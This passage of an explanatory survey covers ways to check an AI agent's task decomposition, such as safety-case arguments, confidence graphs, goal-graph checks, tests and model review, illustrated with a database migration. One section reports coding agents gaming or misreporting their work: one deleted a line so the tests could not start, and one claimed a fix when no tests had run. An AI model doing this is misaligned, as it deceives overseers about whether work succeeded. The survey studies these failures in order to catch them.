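Those properties can be false. For example, the old database cuts off long notes. The migration depends on facts about particular software, whereas the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only Lean's three axioms. Lean also checks the proof of every theorem at the bottom of the tree, but the orchestrator can only check whether the import worked after it has run.

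For these reasons, van Lamsweerde recommends formal analysis only where it is needed. Most of the migration plan can stay in ordinary language. The few statements that define when it is safe to wipe the old database are worth writing formally, because a mistake there is permanent and checking them can take just a few minutes, as the example with four true-or-false facts shows.

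## What can be checked when the goal is stated only in words?

A solver needs exact statements, but most of a plan is written in ordinary language. A requirement such as "without interrupting customers' access to their accounts" has no agreed translation into logic, so no program can prove that a list of subtasks meets it. People and language models can still examine the plan and the work, but their methods differ widely in which faults they can find.

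### Writing down why the subclaims are enough

Engineers of railways, aircraft and nuclear plants often have to argue that a system, such as railway signalling, is acceptably safe when they can't fully prove it. They do this in a safety case, a written argument that divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports the smallest with evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and Rob Weaver described in a 2004 paper, is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. Besides the claims and evidence, the diagram can show the reasoning that connects a claim to its subclaims and the assumptions behind that reasoning.

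For the database migration, part of the argument might be:

- Claim: the company can safely wipe the old database on Friday night.
- Reasoning: wiping it is safe if nobody still needs anything in it.
- Subclaims: every customer record is in the new database, the accounts department has its own copy of the payment histories, and the reporting software no longer reads from the old database.
- Why these suffice: the IT inventory lists customer accounts, accounting and reporting as the only uses of the old database.
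- Evidence: a comparison of the two databases, a confirmation from the accounts department, and a test report.

An agent's plan usually includes something like the subclaims but rarely explains why they suffice. If it did, the manager could disagree with the explanation. For example, the manager may remember that the marketing team copies addresses from the old database every month, which the inventory doesn't mention. Without the explanation, the manager would have to think of marketing unprompted.

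Moving from the subclaims to the claim still requires judgement. If the inventory is out of date, even a well-constructed argument leads to a wrong conclusion, as a proof does when it uses a false domain property.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, used the structure of such arguments to estimate whether an agent had completed its task. Their method reads the trace of one finished run and has four steps:

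1. A language model starts from the claim that the agent succeeded and divides it into subclaims that are each necessary and together sufficient. It can also restate a general claim in terms of the task, so that "the bug is fixed" becomes "the loop processes every item exactly once".
2. The model attaches evidence from the trace to each of the lowest claims, and marks it as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified.
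3. In a separate call for each of these claims, a model estimates the probability that it is true.
4. A program multiplies the probabilities.

The test covered 2,094 runs by agents using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The table compares the method with asking a model how likely it is that the agent succeeded. Both used Qwen-3.8 27B. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and actual success rate, after sorting the runs into ten groups by confidence. The ranking score is the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

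| | SWE-Bench Verified (code repair) | EnterpriseOps-Gym (office software) | SkillsBench (long, varied tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 73.3% | 39.2% | 48.9% |
| Calibration gap, asking directly | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Calibration gap, graph | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Ranking score, asking directly | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Ranking score, graph | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The graphs gave much more realistic probabilities than the direct answers did, but were no better overall at separating successful runs from failed ones. Part of the gain comes from correcting overconfidence. When King and colleagues rescaled the direct answers using runs with known results, the gap fell to 0.16 on the office tasks and 0.14 on SkillsBench, close to what the graphs achieved without rescaling. Rescaling didn't help on code repair. The graphs also need no runs with known results, and they cost only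 $0.04 to $0.07 each.

A reader can also see which claim lowered the estimate. In one run, an agent entered a status that the system rejected, then corrected it and finished the task. The graph recorded the rejection but not the correction, so one claim received a probability of 0.10 and the whole task 0.08. A reader who looked up that step would find the correction and could overrule the estimate.

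Multiplying the claims' probabilities treats any omitted claim as certain, which can make the result too high. Suppose a graph for the migration has three claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.83. If the model left out "customers can log in" and that claim has a probability of 0.10, including it would lower the result to 0.08.

King and colleagues checked whether the subclaims in 300 graphs were sufficient, using only language models as judges. For code repair, the three judges found that the subclaims covered their parent claim in 92% to 99% of cases when GPT-5.6 Sol had built the graph, and in 67% to 82% when Qwen had. Yet Qwen's graphs had smaller calibration gaps on all three benchmarks, so well-calibrated confidence does not indicate a complete decomposition. The judges could have overlooked the same claims that the models building the graphs had missed.

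King and colleagues helped the models with the most important division by writing a definition of success for each benchmark. For code repair, the definition required the agent to meet every stated or implied requirement and break nothing else. The models had to give a reason for including each subclaim, but they did not have to explain why the subclaims together were enough. That explanation is the part of a GSN argument that would help most with omissions.

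### A tidy graph with a goal missing

Some tools check the structure of a goal graph for loops, in which a goal depends on itself, and for goals with no link to a higher one. These checks are fast and reliable, but they can't detect most omissions.

Suppose the migration's top goal is that customers can use their accounts in the new system. It has two subgoals, that the customer records are in the new database and that the website uses that database, and each subgoal has its own subtasks. The graph passes because it has no loops and every subtask serves a goal. But customers can't log in, because no subtask moves their login details. The graph would also pass with that subtask added. Removing a lowest-level goal can't create a loop or separate any other goal from its parent, so these checks can't detect that one is missing.

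In a larger example, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared their system, QUARE, with their own versions of two earlier systems, MARE and iReDev, on five projects. QUARE has five agents propose requirements for a system from different points of view, such as safety and efficiency, then arranges the results as a KAOS goal graph. The graphs from all three systems had no loops and no detected contradictions. But QUARE's requirements covered 98.2% of the applicable clauses in industry standards, while MARE's covered 47.6% and iReDev's 47.8%. On the self-driving car project, MARE's requirements covered only 7.8% of the clauses in the car industry's safety standard.

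The coverage figures are rough, because a language model judged them and they include partly satisfied clauses. It is also unclear why QUARE did so well, because the paper credits a step that looks up the relevant clauses but also reports that this step left the requirements unchanged. Neither problem changes the main finding that graphs with very different content passed the same checks.

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, shows that a graph can lose content and still pass every structural check. Its system keeps only the requirements that survive a formal exchange of objections and replies. Coverage fell from 98.2% to 84.7%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Most of the loss occurred when a later version replaced a requirement without repeating everything in it. The paper acknowledges that nobody outside the system judged whether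 the goal trees were correct.

Three raters scored how well the system justified 21 of its requirements. The average was 4.32 out of 5 when they saw the records of objections and replies, and 3.07 when they saw only the final list. They were judging the explanations, so a requirement could score well and still be wrong.

A program can also step through a plan, as in hierarchical planning, to check that each subtask has what it needs. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for household robots, makes this check and treats achieving the goal as a separate requirement. A robot asked to wash a mug could find it, pick it up and put it in the sink. The robot can do each of these steps, but they leave the mug dirty. In the migration, this check would detect a conversion that produced a format the import can't read, but not the problem with the login details, because no subtask in the plan uses them.

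### What does a passed test support?

Testing each subtask compares the work with something outside the plan, but a passed test can be weaker evidence of success than it seems. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examined 118 software repair attempts by two small coding models.

One fault was in Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold output briefly before displaying it, and a "flush" command releases it at once. Here, a flush command sent to one component never reached the output underneath. Qwen3-Coder made every write to the component also trigger a flush, but the flush command itself still did nothing.

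The official test wrote text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and then checked whether the output had received any flush. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before giving the command, the repair failed. The repair also caused a new error with outputs that support writing but have no flush command. Another model, Devstral, repaired the fault properly and also passed the official test.

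The migration could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the import test checks that the new database contains 10,000 records, but a trial run on Wednesday already put 10,000 there. The test would pass on Friday even if Friday's import did nothing. Emptying the database before Friday's import would make the test depend on that import.

Sometimes a test doesn't run at all. In one repair, Qwen3-Coder deleted a line that the testing software needed to start. When Gao restored the line, the tests ran and showed that the original fault was still there. In another, Devstral reported that it had fixed a fault, although neither of the two required test suites had run any tests.

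Agents can also report a result inaccurately while getting the verdict right. In a separate experiment, models read test records and gave 122 answers. Every verdict was correct, but 16 answers misreported facts about the test, and 11 others claimed more than the test supported.

Broader tests can catch errors that narrow ones miss. In two rounds covering the same three repair tasks, 4 of 12 attempts passed both required checks, but all 12 failed the software's wider set of existing tests. Gao chose the tasks to study how such errors arise, so the numbers don't measure how common the errors are.

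### How well do models find what is missing?

A model can also review its own plan. *CAPER* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a system for laboratory robots, has a language model list the subtasks of an experiment, check them against constraints such as their order, and correct the list until it stops changing. The final list may still contain errors that the model missed.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) measured how well a model reviews its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each, one of every type in the table below. The same model then reviewed them in four ways: in the session that produced the work, a second time in that session, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the work.

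| Planted error | Share found, across the four ways |
|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 40–50% |
| Contradiction | 31–37% |
| Missing functionality | 13–20% |
| No way to recover from a problem | 12–19% |
| Circumstances of use not handled | 9–18% |

The last three types resemble omissions, and the model found them at most about half as often as the other two. The spacecraft records suggested the same pattern for human testers. The gap may be exaggerated, because a program decided whether an error had been found partly by comparing line numbers, and missing functionality has no line of its own. The experiment's records are also imperfect. Song excluded one run whose findings appeared mostly word for word in the script that saved them, and couldn't verify the other runs.

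Reviewing in a new session was better than reviewing a second time in the original session, but not clearly better than reviewing there once. Giving the new session the request didn't seem to help. New sessions found 13% of the missing functionality with the request and 19% without it, but Song didn't test this difference for significance.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Two reviews by the same model overlapped somewhat more than reviews by different models. Both reviews caught 52.2% of the errors that either one found when the model was the same, and 37% to 46% when the models differed. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.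 Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, was no better than Claude reviewing itself.

A reviewer model from another company may still make the same errors as the model it reviews. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of benchmarks. More accurate models were more alike in their errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a chip-design system in which a second agent accepted the first one's errors, and attributes this to the agents' similar training.

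Models also reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often judged that correct code violated its requirements. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a model assessing written requirements missed every unnecessary one, which suggests that it would also be poor at judging whether a plan has unnecessary steps. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a study of manuscript reviews, concludes that models are useful for generating comments under human oversight but not for deciding what passes review.

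### How much should a favourable review count?

The value of a favourable review depends on how often the reviewer would also approve a bad plan. Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, uses a rule from probability theory:

new odds = old odds × (chance of approving good work ÷ chance of approving bad work)

Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being complete, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A reviewer notices a missing subtask 20% of the time, about the best rate in Song's first experiment, and never raises a false alarm. This reviewer approves every complete plan and 80% of incomplete ones, so approval multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. This raises the chance that the plan is complete from 60% to only 65%.

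A second approval raises the probability that a plan is complete to 70% if the two reviewers' errors are independent, and leaves it at 65% if they always miss the same things. One test that catches 95% of incomplete plans would raise it from 60% to 97%. Aksu recommends a check wherever a system divides a task, and warns that shared errors limit what voting can achieve. The paper's evidence comes from a simulation, but the arithmetic holds for any reviewer whose error rates are known.

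### Comparing the checks

| Check | A fault it could find in the migration | A fault it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Links and loops in the goal graph | A subtask that serves no goal | Any missing subtask |
| Matching inputs and outputs | The import can't read the converted file | No subtask moves the login details |
| A test of each subtask | The import skips 200 records | Customers who join after the export are lost |
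| The planner's review of its own plan | Two subtasks contradict each other | Something it didn't think of while planning |
| A review by an independent model | A standard precaution that the planner forgot | A fact about this company that neither model knows |
| A test of the result against the request | Customers can't log in, for whatever reason | A need that the request never mentioned |

Only the last check compares the whole result with what the manager asked for, so it can reveal an omission even if nobody knows which subtask was missing. But it happens at the end, when the agent may already have done something irreversible. An independent reviewer can act earlier. Wang and colleagues estimate that one could have had a chance to catch the problem in most of their failed runs, though people who review agents' work also miss many errors.

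### A procedure for reviewing a decomposition

The following procedure combines the methods and findings described so far. Most of the evidence supports the idea behind a step but doesn't test the step itself.

1. **Restate the purpose.** Before reading the plan, write down what the request is for. The manager wants customers to go on using their accounts after the old licence ends, and moving the records is only part of that. Liu and colleagues' models did better when told to treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needed, which supports looking beyond the wording, but they didn't have to write out a purpose.

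2. **Write each subtask's assumptions.** Comparing what the import assumes with what the export guarantees, for example, reveals the customers who join in between. Zhao and colleagues found that unverified assumptions were the most common cause of decisive errors in coding agents, which shows that the problem is real but not that a written list solves it.

3. **Suppose every subtask succeeds, and ask how the goal could still fail.** This is the solver's question in ordinary words. It directs attention away from execution errors and towards missing subtasks. The closest evidence is Porter and Votta's finding that inspectors with a step-by-step procedure found more faults than those with a checklist. If models answer the question too, Song's results favour asking two capable ones separately and combining their answers.

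4. **Trace each constraint to a brief.** Go through the request for words such as "without", "never", "only" and "before", and find the brief that contains each condition. "Without interrupting customers' access" should appear in the brief for every subtask that could interrupt it. This step has strong indirect evidence. Sun and colleagues' agents stopped choosing forbidden actions once the researchers restored the full condition to damaged handoffs. Their experiment shows why the condition must be in the brief, not how reliably a reviewer would notice that it is missing.

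5. **Test the result against the request.** Write the tests from the request before the work starts, so that they don't simply repeat the plan. For the migration, the agent could move a copy of the data first, and someone could then try to log in, change an address and open an account. Gao's repairs that passed the required checks but failed the broader tests are direct evidence for testing more than the subtasks. Cemri and colleagues' software agents also completed more tasks when work continued until every review was approved, though that change affected more than testing.

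The manager should run some of these tests personally. A program can only compare the result with what someone wrote down, but the manager may notice that a customer who left last year can log in again, even though the request never mentioned closed accounts.
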